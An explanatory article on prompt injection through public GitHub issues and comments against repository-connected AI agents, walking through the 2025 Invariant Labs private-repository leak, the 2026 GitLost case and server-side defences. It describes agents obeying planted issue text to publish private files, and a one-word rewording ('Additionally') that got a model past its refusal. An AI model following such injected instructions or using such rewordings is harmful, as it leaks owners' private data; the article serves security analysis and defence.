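# Prompt injection through public issues and comments against agents connected to code repositories

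## How an agent comes to read strangers' text with a repository token in hand

Prompt injection through public issues is an attack on AI agents that work with code repositories. The attacker writes instructions into a bug report, a proposed code change or a comment on a public project, where almost anyone may write. A developer's agent later reads that text during ordinary work and may carry out the instructions with the developer's permissions. The attacker doesn't need a stolen password or a fault in the hosting service's code. In May 2025 Invariant Labs, which sells security tools for agents, used one public issue to make an assistant publish details from its user's private repositories (*GitHub MCP Exploited*, 2025). Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo of the security company Radware have since found planted instructions in live issues of Google's and OpenAI's projects (*Who Is Prompt-Injecting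 Coding Agents?*, 2026).

### Who may write on a public project

A repository holds a project's files and the history of every change to them. Anyone can read a public repository, while GitHub defines a private one as visible only to its creator and the collaborators the creator names. A project's maintainers are the people with write access who run it, and an outside account is any account without write access.

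An issue is a report or request that a user files with a project. It has a title and a free-text description. In GitHub's example, a reader opens an issue because a blue banner makes some text in the Chinese documentation unreadable, and suggests another colour. Other people discuss the fix, and a contributor then sends in a pull request, which is a proposed change to the files with its own title, description and discussion (GitLab calls it a merge request). Outsiders usually prepare a pull request in a fork, their own copy of the repository. GitHub requires write access to the branch that holds the change, and the owner of a fork always has that access (*Creating a pull request from a fork*). A review comment is a remark on particular lines of a pull request.

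GitHub separates permission to post text from permission to change code. Under GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the lowest role, read, is enough to open issues, send pull requests from forks and submit reviews. Every account has read access to public repositories, and *Creating an issue* confirms that this is enough to open an issue wherever issues are enabled. Pushing code, merging pull requests and submitting reviews that count towards required approvals all need the write role.

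Projects can reduce this exposure by limiting who can open issues. In June 2026, GitHub gave administrators an optional setting that restricts new issues to people with write access, matching an existing limit on pull requests (*Restrict issue creation to collaborators only*, 2026). In August, it let trusted helpers who sort issues open them too (*Triage role can bypass issue creation restrictions*, 2026). The setting was meant more to reduce volume than to improve security. In Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues* (2026), Mike McQuaid of the package manager Homebrew complained of repeated, near-identical submissions that AI had accelerated. A project that closes its issue tracker to strangers also loses their bug reports, which are the reason most trackers were open.

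### Three ways to connect an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. When the model outputs a request to use a tool, the program runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then continues. To act on a repository, the agent also needs a token, a string of characters that a program presents to the hosting service instead of a password. The token carries permissions over a set of repositories, and the service grants any request within those permissions, regardless of who prompted it.

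Many developers connect an assistant on their own machine, such as Claude Desktop or the code editors VS Code and Cursor, to their repositories through a tool server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format for such servers, and GitHub (2026) publishes the GitHub MCP server in hosted and local versions. The user signs in or supplies a personal access token. By default, the server offers tools for repositories, issues, pull requests and user profiles, so the assistant gets tools for both reading issues and writing to projects.

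Other assistants are part of the hosting site itself. Copilot Chat, GitHub's question-answering assistant, works with the permissions of whoever is asking, according to TechRepublic's *GitHub Copilot Flaw Allowed Silent Data Theft*. When a maintainer asks it about a stranger's pull request, it can therefore read everything the maintainer can. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent also writes code for issues assigned to it, working in a temporary environment behind a firewall. GitHub lets only users with write access start this agent, limits its pushes to a single branch and leaves the merge to a human. GitHub still lists prompt injection among the agent's risks, because someone can hide messages in an issue that a maintainer later assigns to it.

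An agent can also run in a workflow, an automated job that GitHub Actions runs on a temporary machine called a runner. No one has to type a request: when a stranger opens an issue, the job starts, and a triage agent labels the issue or checks it for duplicates. Nakibly and Babo distinguish these triage agents from agents that review pull requests, coding agents that implement changes, and agents in continuous integration, the automatic building and testing of code. The continuous integration agents have a shell (a command line on the runner) and often have access to tokens and other secrets. Nakibly and Babo say that all four groups commonly hold a GitHub token, and that many of the agents start on events that any account can trigger.

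### One request, from prompt to returned text

Suppose a developer has connected Claude Desktop to the GitHub MCP server and asks it to look at the open issues in a public repository. Invariant Labs used almost the same request in its demonstration. Before the developer sends the request, the model's input, called its context, already contains general instructions from the assistant's maker and the name, description and parameters of every available tool. The request is then added to that context.

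The model cannot fetch the issues itself, so it writes a call to a tool named `list_issues`, which requires the repository's owner and name. The issue state is optional, but the tool also returns closed issues if it is omitted, so the model has to set it to match the word "open". By default, Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call, though Invariant Labs remarks, without giving a figure, that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even an attentive user would approve this call, because it does what the user asked.

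The server then sends the request to GitHub with the developer's token and passes the answer back. The assistant adds the answer to the context and runs the model again on all of it. The input now holds the maker's instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's request, the model's own call, and the titles and descriptions that outsiders typed into the issue form, usually as stored, without the formatting a person sees on the page. The model can call `issue_read` for more detail on one issue, with a separate option for fetching comments, and this brings in more text from outsiders.

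If the issues are harmless, the model now writes a summary and the loop ends. But if one contains a paragraph of hostile instructions, the model may follow them by making another tool call, such as `create_pull_request`. That tool takes a free-text description and, like `list_issues`, the owner and name of a repository. The owner and name can change from one call to the next, so a session that began with a public project can move on to any other repository the token covers. The May 2025 leak depended on this.

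GitHub's API returns a review comment's text along with a field for the author's relation to the project. In a sample record, the text is "Great stuff!" and the field reads "NONE". Ordinary code can use such a field to discard outsiders' comments before the model receives them. If an assistant only copies the field into the context, the model still reads the comments. In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional filter called lockdown mode to its MCP server. With it on, a request for a single issue or pull request on a public repository returns an error if the author lacks push access, and the tools that fetch comments omit those by such authors. When it introduced the mode, GitHub said that an agent working on public repositories may encounter content from people without push access.

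### Instructions and data in one sequence

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in content that a model will process while it works for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model follows it, although the developer meant the CV only as material to judge.

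The comparison in his title is with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. An attacker types a fragment of database language into a form field, and a carelessly written site pastes it into a query that the database then runs. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the query's structure and the user's value separately, so the database never interprets the value as a command, whatever characters it contains. This works because a database treats commands and values as different kinds of thing.

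A language model has no such division to enforce. It takes a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text (unrelated to the tokens that grant access to repositories), and predicts the next one from those before it. Developers put markers around the user's turn and the results of tools, and they train models to give some parts of the input more weight than others. However, the markers are part of the same sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency. David C describes detection, training and marking as attempts to overlay a distinction on a technology that lacks it. He concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is. His argument is based on how models work, so measurement is still needed to establish how often a particular model will obey a particular issue.

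Issues make the separation harder still, because a good issue is full of instructions. It includes the commands that reproduce the bug and the output the program should print, and a coding agent that ignored all of this would be useless. It is therefore hard to tell an attack from a report by wording alone. Nakibly and Babo matched 3,721 phrases typical of injections against a month of GitHub text. After excluding the output of AI review tools and anything by repository owners, they read the remaining 123 candidates and judged 116 to be false alarms. Of these, 53 were ordinary English such as "return exactly" or "new instructions", and another 29 were security reports or discussions that quoted attacks. Such a filter also misses attacks that are phrased differently.

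The same two researchers used language models to classify suspicious text, so they had to protect those models too. They enclosed each sample in delimiters, removed any forged copies of the delimiters from the sample, and told the model never to follow instructions between them. Precautions like these make a model less likely to obey such instructions, but they don't provide the guarantee that a database does.

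### The confused deputy

Security engineers called this kind of failure the confused deputy problem before language models existed. A confused deputy is a program that has permissions an attacker lacks and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. The attacker does this by shaping a request that the program makes.

On GitHub, a stranger can open an issue on an owner's public repository but cannot read the owner's private ones. The owner's agent can do both, and GitHub accepts its requests because they carry a valid token. Nakibly and Babo contrast this with a README, the introductory file that a project's maintainers write and visitors' agents read. An attack through a README would have to come from maintainers willing to harm the users of their own software. With issues and comments, outsiders write the text and the maintainers' agents read it.

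A conventional program can avoid the confusion by tracking whose request it is serving and checking that person's rights. An agent generates each tool call from its entire context, with no reliable record of which sentence prompted the call. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage on the assumption that an attacker could directly use every tool the model can call. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is handling.

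Under this rule, an agent reading a stranger's issue would have only the permissions of an outside account. It could comment and open more issues, but it could not read private code or merge anything. Even an agent that only labels issues would break the rule, because GitHub reserves labelling for the triage role and above. Most projects that want a useful agent will give it more authority than the people whose text it reads.

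### Neighbouring attacks

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to break its maker's rules. When the injection comes through a malicious issue, the developer using the agent is the victim and has asked for nothing improper. The issue's author has no access to the developer's session and may never learn which assistant read the text.

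Tool poisoning also works on an assistant connected through MCP, but it requires a malicious or compromised server, and the attacker's instructions are in a tool's description, which the model receives before any work starts. Invariant Labs stressed that its own attack used entirely trustworthy tools, and that GitHub could not fix the weakness by patching the server alone. The firm recommended its own scanner and policy engine as part of the remedy, but the technical point does not depend on them, because a server that faithfully returns an issue will also return whatever an attacker wrote in it.

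Shell injection in workflows can start from the same issue form but involves no model. A workflow inserts an issue's title straight into a command line, a stranger opens an issue whose title contains shell syntax, and the runner executes it. This closely resembles SQL injection and has a similar fix, which is to pass the title to the command as a separate value. Nakibly and Babo excluded 30 payloads of this type from their count of attacks on agents. An issue that gets an agent to run such a command with its own shell tool does count as prompt injection, because a model reads the text and issues the command.

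## The May 2025 leak of private repositories through a public issue

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs published their demonstration, in which they played both the attacker and the victim, on 26 May 2025. Their GitHub account, ukend0464, had a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal projects and sensitive details about the account's supposed owner. The owner used Claude Desktop with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent Anthropic model. The GitHub MCP server gave the assistant access to all of these repositories.

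The planted issue, on the game's public page, read like a friendly suggestion. It praised the game, complained that its author deserved more recognition, and proposed reading the README of every repository the author had, adding a chapter about the author to the game's README, and listing the author's other projects there. It also claimed that the author did not care about privacy. The text was in plain, visible English, with no code and no order to ignore earlier instructions. Simon Willison, an open-source developer who discussed Invariant Labs' post the same day, saw the request to list the author's other projects as the key to the attack, since the agent could see the private ones too.

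### The run, call by call

Filing the issue took only the permission that any outside account has. After that the attacker had nothing more to do but wait.

According to the copy of Invariant Labs' post in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports on AI failures, the owner then typed, "Have a look at issues in my open source repo pacman and address them!" By writing "address them", the owner asked the agent to act on whatever the issues requested, not only summarize them, so the request covered a suggestion to improve the README.

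The agent first used the owner's token to fetch the game's issues, which anyone could have read without a token. This put the planted instructions into the model's context.

To carry out the attacker's instructions, the agent had to find the owner's other repositories and read files in them. These calls also used the owner's token, so GitHub allowed the agent to read the owner's private files. The agent was now the confused deputy. GitHub did not check the attacker's account because that account never requested the files.

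The agent then wrote what it had collected into a change to the game's files and opened a pull request. The owner had the write access this required, and opening a pull request was a normal way to do what the owner had asked. The published text included the names of private projects, including Jupiter Star, a plan to move to South America, and the owner's salary. On Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs pointed readers to the agent's response to the issue and joked that it was "tail-wiggling" about completing the exploit.

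Anyone, including the attacker, could now read the pull request. According to heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the private details did not reach the README itself, because a pull request only proposes a change. But they were already public, so refusing to merge would not have helped the owner.

GitHub authorised every call, and each decision was correct for the account whose token it received. The software company Tessl described the model as skipping the authorisation engine that decides whether a user may see the data, which is mistaken if it refers to GitHub's checks.

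### What the confirmation prompts could have caught

Because of Claude Desktop's default prompts, the leak needed an owner who approved every call or who had chosen "Always Allow".

The best chance to stop the attack was when the agent tried to read private repositories. The owner had mentioned only the Pac-Man game, so reading any other repository was plainly outside the request. The later call to open a pull request looked like ordinary work, and the owner would have found the salary in it only by reading the full text of the proposed change.

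DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* notes that under the MCP specification, humans should approve tool calls, but that heavy users of agents suffer from confirmation fatigue. Approval protects them only if they check every detail of every action. Each prompt also covers only one call, so the owner has to notice unaided when a request in a public repository is touching a private one. In the Hacker News discussion of Invariant Labs' post, one participant asked whether a reviewer would ever see a warning about that connection.

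Standing approval takes away this chance as well. If it applies to a tool by name, an owner who allows `get_file_contents` while working on the game has also allowed it for every private repository the token covers. Herkos, which makes an auditing tool for agents, acknowledges the same weakness in its own product in *Exfil through an approved tool*. The product can restrict an agent to a list of permitted tools, but the owner had legitimately permitted `create_pull_request`, so it would have let the leak through and only kept a signed record of the call.

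### How much one staged run establishes

Invariant Labs showed one successful run and did not report how many it attempted. The run shows that Claude 4 Opus could follow instructions in such an issue, but not how often it would. The firm also wrote that the weakness affects any agent that uses the server, whatever the model. This is true of access, since the server uses the same token for every model. But models may differ in whether they obey the issue, and the experiments focused on Claude Desktop.

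Nobody lost real data in the demonstration, and Milanta and Beurer-Kellner's post reports no attack on an actual user. They say their security analyser helped them find the flow "in the wild", meaning that they applied it to GitHub's published server.

Invariant Labs also sells the tools that its post recommends as remedies. This is a reason for caution about its claim that many off-the-shelf injection detectors miss the attack, because the post names no detectors and gives no rates. It is not a reason to doubt the run, since others can inspect the public issue and pull request it left.

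Three weeks later, *Detecting Autonomous Chaos* (Mehta, 2025), a post for Straiker, another company that sells defences for agents, described the same attack repeated on test repositories. The agent again read private README files and put their contents, along with personal details, into a proposed change to a public README. The post is evidence from outside Invariant Labs that the attack can work, but it too reports no real victim and no success rate.

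Mehta also tried AlignmentCheck, a monitor in the LlamaFirewall toolkit that examines an agent's reasoning for signs that it has drifted from the user's goal. It gave a contradictory result, flagging the action for human review while explaining that reading the README files was aligned with the task of addressing the issue. The explanation treated the attacker's request as part of the user's task, the same mistake the agent had made. When the owner has asked an agent to deal with the issues, a monitor that compares the agent's actions with that request has little basis for flagging them.

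### Could GitHub have prevented it?

Invariant Labs called its finding a critical vulnerability affecting the GitHub MCP server, but wrote in the same post that the server's code was not flawed and that the fix belonged in the system around the agent. The firm's conclusion that GitHub alone could not patch the problem depends on three premises of unequal strength.

The evidence suggests that the server worked as intended, since GitHub granted no permission that the owner lacked. According to heise, the demonstration used no bug in the server, and DevClass described everything in the demonstration as working as designed.

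The argument also assumes that a server which delivers issues must deliver malicious ones, but a server can filter issues by author. Filtering by wording alone would not be enough, since the planted issue looked like an ordinary suggestion. GitHub also records each author's standing on the project, so a server can withhold everything outsiders write without judging the content. DevClass reported that someone had already proposed such a filter on the server's issue tracker, and considered the idea interesting but crude because it would also remove many useful contributions.

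The remaining premise is that individually permitted calls combined to cause the harm, and that only the agent system can observe the combination. Participants in the Hacker News thread on Invariant Labs' post argued over this. One blamed the server for allowing any session to mix public and private repositories. Another replied that these were separate tool calls and asked how the server could detect that they interacted.

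Each call that reads or changes a repository names the repository and its owner, and GitHub records which repositories are private. A server that kept a record of each session could therefore block writes to public repositories after returning private content, without determining why the agent attempted the write. Invariant Labs recommends limiting each session to one repository, which requires comparing only the owner and repository names in successive calls. The firm offers to enforce this rule with its own product, but GitHub's server receives the same names and could enforce it too.

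The table applies this to the Pac-Man run. Some of these measures now exist in GitHub's server, while others are proposals.

| Change to the server | Would it have stopped this run? |
|---|---|
| Withhold issues by accounts that cannot push code | Yes, provided the filter covers lists of issues as well as single ones |
| Remove invisible characters and hidden markup | No, because the planted text was plainly visible |
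| Block calls that contain passwords or keys | No, because a salary and a travel plan are neither |
| Offer only tools that read | Yes, but the agent could not have proposed any fixes either |
| Refuse public writes after private reads in the same session | Yes, at the cost of some honest work that spans both |
| Ask the owner before every write to a public repository | Only if the owner had read the proposed text |

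GitHub's lockdown mode, the optional filter on authors described earlier, might have missed the planted text if it covered only the tools named in GitHub's announcement. Those tools included `issue_read` but not `list_issues`, and according to Invariant Labs, the planted text takes effect as soon as the agent queries the repository's list of issues. GitHub's documentation for its agent workflows describes lockdown mode more broadly, as showing only items from users with push access. A filter that did this everywhere would have kept the planted issue from the model.

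Server-side changes could therefore have stopped this particular run, so Invariant Labs' conclusion is too strong if it is meant to cover this case. The conclusion is correct for agents in general. If the same assistant could also send email, it could read a private file through GitHub's server and email the contents to the attacker, in a call that GitHub never receives. GitHub's server could prevent that only by withholding the hostile text or the private file.

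### GitHub's response

Invariant Labs' post does not give the date the firm reported the problem to GitHub, and it includes no reply from GitHub. Neither heise nor DevClass quoted GitHub in its coverage.

Herkos later wrote that it could find no vendor response. It says a community member filed a report reproducing the attack in August 2025, as issue 844 on the server's public tracker, and that the report went stale without an official answer. Only Herkos makes this claim, and even if it is accurate, GitHub could still have discussed the matter privately with the researchers. Herkos also notes that the flaw has no CVE, the identifier the security industry assigns to published vulnerabilities, and connects this with Invariant Labs' decision to present the flaw as an architectural problem.

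On 13 August 2025, eleven weeks after the demonstration, GitHub announced that the hosted version of its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for exposed secrets and block them by default. GitHub presented this as protection against issues and comments that trick agents into handing over credentials, and acknowledged that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. It would not have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs reported, which included no such secrets.

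Lockdown mode followed on 10 December, together with a filter for hidden text. Neither announcement mentions Invariant Labs, but GitHub illustrated the filter with a hidden instruction to list the user's private repositories, which is close to the visible instruction in the planted issue.

### Whose flaw it was

The security blog flyingpenguin criticized the demonstration most harshly. Its post *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* (RBAC is role-based access control) accused Invariant Labs of presenting a careless configuration as a critical vulnerability to sell a product. The post argued that the owner had to give the agent far too much access and then disable the confirmation prompts or click through them without reading. It recommended using one of GitHub's fine-grained tokens, which a user can limit to chosen repositories.

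The criticism is right that a token limited to the Pac-Man repository would have prevented the leak, because GitHub would have refused the private reads. But flyingpenguin goes too far in claiming that this eliminates the attack surface. The agent would still have read the planted issue and could still have followed it inside the game's repository, where it had permission to make changes. The post also mocks a vulnerability "affecting 14k+ users", but Invariant Labs had written that the server had 14,000 stars, which are bookmarks that GitHub users place on projects.

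Replying for Invariant Labs to similar objections on Hacker News, Beurer-Kellner agreed that overly broad tokens were part of the problem. But he wrote that people want general agents without having to grant access to one repository at a time, so they hand over broad tokens and trust the model. Other participants blamed the form for creating tokens. One imagined a user who faces 20 to 30 permissions, gives up, and creates a non-expiring token with access to everything, and another replied that this had happened to them. GitHub's advice did little to discourage this. In July 2025, its instructions for the local server told users to enable whatever permissions they felt comfortable granting their AI tools.

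Heise partly blamed the Model Context Protocol, which it said neglected security, citing session identifiers in web addresses and weak guidance on authentication. These may be real defects, but neither played a part in this leak. The attacker did not steal a session or impersonate anyone, and stricter authentication would only have confirmed that the token belonged to the owner.

Willison blamed what he calls the "lethal trifecta", an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send information out. Before the demonstration, he had worried mainly that users would combine the three by accident when they connected several MCP servers. In his comment on Invariant Labs' findings, he wrote that GitHub's server supplies all three in one package. On Hacker News, another participant argued that the danger was obvious and that standard security practice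 trivially solved it. Willison replied that he didn't think it was obvious to people at all.

The run supports him on this point. The owner installed one server from the company that hosts the code and asked for help with one public project. The request did not mention private repositories, and the installation did not look like combining risky tools. A narrower token would have protected this owner, as flyingpenguin says, but only someone who already understood the attack had a strong reason to create one. Willison advised only caution and wrote that he did not know the best fix.

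## Flows from private to public repositories as a general pattern

The Pac-Man leak began with a public issue, passed through private files and ended in a public pull request. Other agents and tools can produce the same sequence. Security researchers have two terms for the danger, toxic agent flow and lethal trifecta. The terms overlap, but an owner who has dealt with the trifecta may still face harm from a toxic agent flow.

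### Two definitions

Invariant Labs introduced the term "toxic agent flow" in its post on the demonstration to describe the use of indirect prompt injection to trigger a malicious sequence of tool calls. Each tool and call can be legitimate on its own, as in the Pac-Man run. The firm's examples of harm were leaking data and executing malicious code, so a toxic agent flow doesn't have to involve private data.

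The term has since acquired a wider and a narrower sense. In July 2025 Invariant Labs (2025), by then the research division of the security company Snyk, described toxic flows as tool sequences that would lead to security violations when the agent runs. To find them in advance, the firm's scanner maps the sequences of calls an agent could make, records how trustworthy each tool's content is, how sensitive its data is and whether it can send data out, and then scores the dangerous sequences. The number of combinations grows quickly, since ten tools form 1,024 subsets. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* uses the term only for leaks, in which an agent goes from attacker-controlled instructions to sensitive data and then to a point where the data leaves.

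The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for an agent's combination of private data, hostile instructions and a way to send data out. Three weeks after the Pac-Man demonstration, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defined the last two elements more precisely. The hostile instructions come from untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control, and the way to send data out is any external communication that could carry the data to the attacker.

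The trifecta describes an agent's set-up, so an owner can check for it from a list of tools and permissions before anything goes wrong. A toxic agent flow is the chain of calls an attacker would use. The list does not show that chain, or at which call someone could interrupt it. Willison's definition of the trifecta also covers only theft. If an issue causes an agent to add a harmful line to a public project's code, that is a toxic agent flow in Invariant Labs' sense, even though the agent has read nothing private and sent nothing out.

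An assistant that has read private data can also leak it without another tool call, by writing it into a web address in its reply. Willison counts loading an image, or offering the user a link to click, among the ways data can get out. Such leaks fall under the trifecta but fit badly with a definition based on tool sequences.

The order of events matters less than Snyk's wording suggests. An agent may read private code for its owner's purposes, then open the hostile issue an hour later in the same session. The code is still in its context, so the agent can leak it with a single public comment. The outgoing step only has to come after both the private data and the hostile text have reached the model.

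### Why removing one element is not enough

Removing any one of Willison's three elements stops an attacker from stealing data through the agent. Without private data there is nothing to steal, without untrusted content the attacker cannot give the agent instructions, and without a way to send it out, the data stays where it is. Each of these measures still leaves other harms possible.

An agent that can reach only public repositories may still have permission to change them, so a hostile issue can lead it to alter code that thousands of users install. If an agent reads public issues but can write only to private repositories, a hostile issue can still make it damage the private code or give its owner a false summary. An agent can also publish private material by mistake, without any hostile text.

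Willison listed more than a dozen attacks of this kind on products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others, and wrote that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route data could leave by. Blocking that route is harder on a code-hosting site. A chatbot loses little if it can't load images from unknown addresses, but an agent that answers issues has to post text where the people who filed them can read it.

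GitHub's *Under the hood* (March 2026) described how a hijacked agent in the company's own product could find credentials and encode them in public issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub's first mitigation was to isolate the agent in a container behind a firewall. A firewall can block unknown websites, but it can't stop leaks through a GitHub channel that the workflow's author has deliberately opened.

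### GitLost

The product was GitHub Agentic Workflows, which GitHub began previewing in February 2026. A maintainer writes a Markdown file that describes in plain English what should happen when, for example, someone opens an issue. A GitHub tool compiles the file into an ordinary workflow, and an AI agent carries out the instructions on the runner. The agent proposes each comment or pull request, and a separate job with its own permissions posts it. GitHub calls these proposals safe outputs.

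On 6 July 2026, Sasi Levi reported in *GitLost* that a public issue could make such an agent publish a private file. Levi leads research at Noma Labs, part of Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents. He tested this on Noma's own repositories, a public one called `poc` and a private one called `testlocal`. The workflow in `poc` started when an issue was assigned to someone, read its title and description, and posted a comment in reply. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including the private ones.

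Noma wrote its issue as a follow-up from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It contained a harmless point about the colour of a login page, then a request for the contents of the public repository's README, then a request for the same file from `testlocal`. As in the Pac-Man issue, the text was fully visible, and a colleague might have made any of the requests.

The agent started only after the issue was assigned. Levi wrote that a GitHub automation assigned it, whereas mcp.directory's *GitLost*, an analysis on a site about MCP tools, reported that the researchers did so themselves. A real attacker would have to wait for a maintainer, or an automation the maintainer had set up, to assign the issue. Levi also wrote that the attack worked with other triggers.

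The agent treated the questions in the issue as its task. It fetched the README files with its GitHub tools and drafted an answer, which the separate job posted publicly under the issue. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), the same run also tried a third repository, a public one with no README. The private README held only a heading and a few words of no value, but an attacker could have used the issue to request any other file that the agent's credential covered.

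#### The rewording

Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reported that the agent's model refused a standalone request for the private file. Noma tried variations and found that the request succeeded when the word "Additionally" came before it. The model then treated the request as a continuation of work already under way.

The published accounts disagree about which safeguard failed. Expert Insights credited the refusals to GitHub Copilot's built-in guardrails, but the workflow file that mcp.directory reproduced names Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The mcp.directory site blamed the threat-detection job, a separate check that scans the agent's proposed output before GitHub publishes it. Levi wrote that the added word led the model to "reframe its output rather than refuse it", so the refusals sound more like the model declining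 a request than a scanner rejecting a finished comment.

In either case, an attacker who can file many issues can also try many wordings. Willison sees this weakness in products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. The run shows that the safeguard could fail, but one successful attack after repeated attempts doesn't establish how often it fails.

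#### Restrictions that did not help

GitHub's other restrictions worked but did not prevent the leak. The workflow's declared permissions and its token for the GitHub MCP server were both read-only, so the agent could not have altered `testlocal`. The only output the author allowed was a comment. As mcp.directory pointed out, the settings limited the agent's actions but not the text it could post. Nothing compared where that text came from with who would read it.

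The setup also filtered content by author. GitHub documents four trust levels for content, and by default an agent on a public repository receives only content rated "approved" or above. mcp.directory listed this filter among the active defences but didn't explain how the issue got past it. If Noma filed the issue from an account whose content the filter allows, the test is weaker evidence of what a complete stranger could have done. Levi's phrase "unauthenticated attacker" is imprecise in any case, since opening an issue on GitHub requires an account.

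#### Whether GitHub was at fault

Several developers objected on the test issue that Noma had created the danger. The workflow's declared permissions covered only its own repository. Access to `testlocal` came from a separate personal access token that the researchers had created and scoped to their private repositories. GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* confirms that an agentic workflow cannot read other repositories by default, and that its author has to supply such a token to allow this. One objector also quoted GitHub's advice to give each token access to only the minimum set of repositories.

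mcp.directory replied that every proof of concept has to set up the conditions it tests, and that the useful question is how many organisations have connected a broad token to an agent that answers public issues. The site bet that the number was above zero, and probably higher than most security teams had checked for, but it offered no count. Without one, Noma's finding supports a narrower claim than its post made. It shows that this configuration leaks. It does not show that an organisation using the default settings is exposed, as the label "critical vulnerability" might lead readers to think.

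The objectors went too far when they added that GitHub could not prevent such a leak. GitHub knew that `testlocal` was private and that the issue was public, and a rule against this flow would need no other information. The defaults also allowed broad access once an owner had supplied a token. The setting that limits which repositories the agent may read is optional, and GitHub's documentation gives its default as "all".

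#### GitHub's response and the current state

Noma told GitHub about the finding before publishing, and GitHub knew the post was coming. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, Noma proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not added it. GitHub did not answer a request for comment from The Register, a technology news site. In the days after publication, mcp.directory found no code fix, public statement or CVE.

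Six days after Noma's post, contributors to the open-source project were working on a setting called `private-to-public-flows`. It lets a workflow's author exempt named servers from a restriction on such flows, or turn the restriction off. This opt-out implies that the restriction applies by default, but it doesn't show that GitHub built the restriction in response to Noma.

GitHub made Agentic Workflows generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). The released version keeps the read-only defaults and the separate jobs for writing. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) noted that these protections do not cover workflows that grant the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs, so safety still depends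 on how each author configures a workflow.

### Counting the paths

Suppose an organisation has 20 repositories, 6 public and 14 private, and gives its agent one token that covers them all. Strangers can open issues in any of the 6 public repositories, and the agent can post text in any of them, so there are 6 entry points and 6 outlets. The 14 private repositories are the sources. Each attack path combines one entry point, one source and one outlet, so there are 6 × 14 × 6 = 504 paths.

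| Arrangement | Calculation | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| One token for 6 public and 14 private repositories | 6 × 14 × 6 | 504 |
| The same, but the agent can reply only where the issue was filed | 6 × 14 × 1 | 84 |
| The same token, with issues open to strangers in only one repository | 1 × 14 × 6 | 84 |
| One public and one private repository | 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 |
| A token for the 6 public repositories only | 6 × 0 × 6 | 0 |

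The number is how many paths an owner would have to close one by one. An organisation with 504 paths is not 504 times as likely to suffer a leak as an organisation with one, since an attacker needs only a single path. The Noma run involved one public repository, where the agent read the malicious issue and posted its reply, and one private repository, from which it took a file.

Since the number of paths is a product, it reaches zero only if one of its factors is zero. As Willison argues, the owner has to remove all the entry points, all the sources or all the outlets. Reducing a factor helps less than it seems to. If an organisation closes five of its six issue trackers to strangers, the number of paths falls from 504 to 84, but a stranger can still reach all 14 private repositories through the remaining tracker.

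The count is also too low for many real agents. It includes each public repository only once, although an agent might post a comment, a pull request or a file there. It leaves out outlets beyond GitHub, such as an email tool, and any new public repositories the agent could create. A zero in the last column means that no private repository can leak, but a hostile issue could still cause the agent to damage the six public projects.

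### Hard cases

A token confined to one public repository can't read any private repositories, so the lethal trifecta seems to be absent. Whether it is absent also depends on the machine the agent runs on. An agent that can run shell commands may find configuration files, login keys for other servers and workflow logs, all of which GitHub listed as places where a hijacked agent could discover credentials. Those credentials are private data, and the public repository supplies both the hostile text and a place to leak the credentials. If the agent has only GitHub tools and can't reach any secrets, the trifecta is absent, but a toxic agent flow is still possible if the agent can change the project.

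Private repositories with outside collaborators create a different problem. If the organisation in the example invites a contractor into one of its 14 private repositories, the contractor can post and read in that repository and the six public ones, but cannot read the other 13. This gives the contractor 7 × 13 × 7 = 637 paths, more than a stranger has. Some of these paths involve no public repository, since the agent could copy text from one private repository into a comment in another. In general, a person who can post and read in k of the 20 repositories has k × (20 − k) × k paths.

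GitHub's default author filter does not help here because its minimum trust level is "approved" on public repositories but "none" on private ones. The agent therefore receives everything that collaborators write in a private repository. This default is reasonable if all the collaborators are colleagues, but too permissive if one is a contractor who has a grudge or whose password has been stolen.

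A more exact definition would be based on who can read the data, not on whether repositories are private or public. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a notation that gives every piece of data and every agent a secrecy label and an integrity label. The secrecy label records which repository the data came from, and the integrity label records how far to trust it, so code merged into the main branch ranks above an anonymous comment. With these labels, a leak is any write that carries data to people who have no right to read the repository it came from. A move from private to public is the most obvious example, but the definition also covers the contractor's case.

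### PixelLeak, a leak with no attacker

In September 2026, researchers at Glow Labs began notifying companies whose internal screenshots they had found on public GitHub pages. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* reports more than 13,000 images from over 300 organisations, spread over more than 900 repositories. The images included customer billing records and unreleased features. Glow Labs named the problem PixelLeak.

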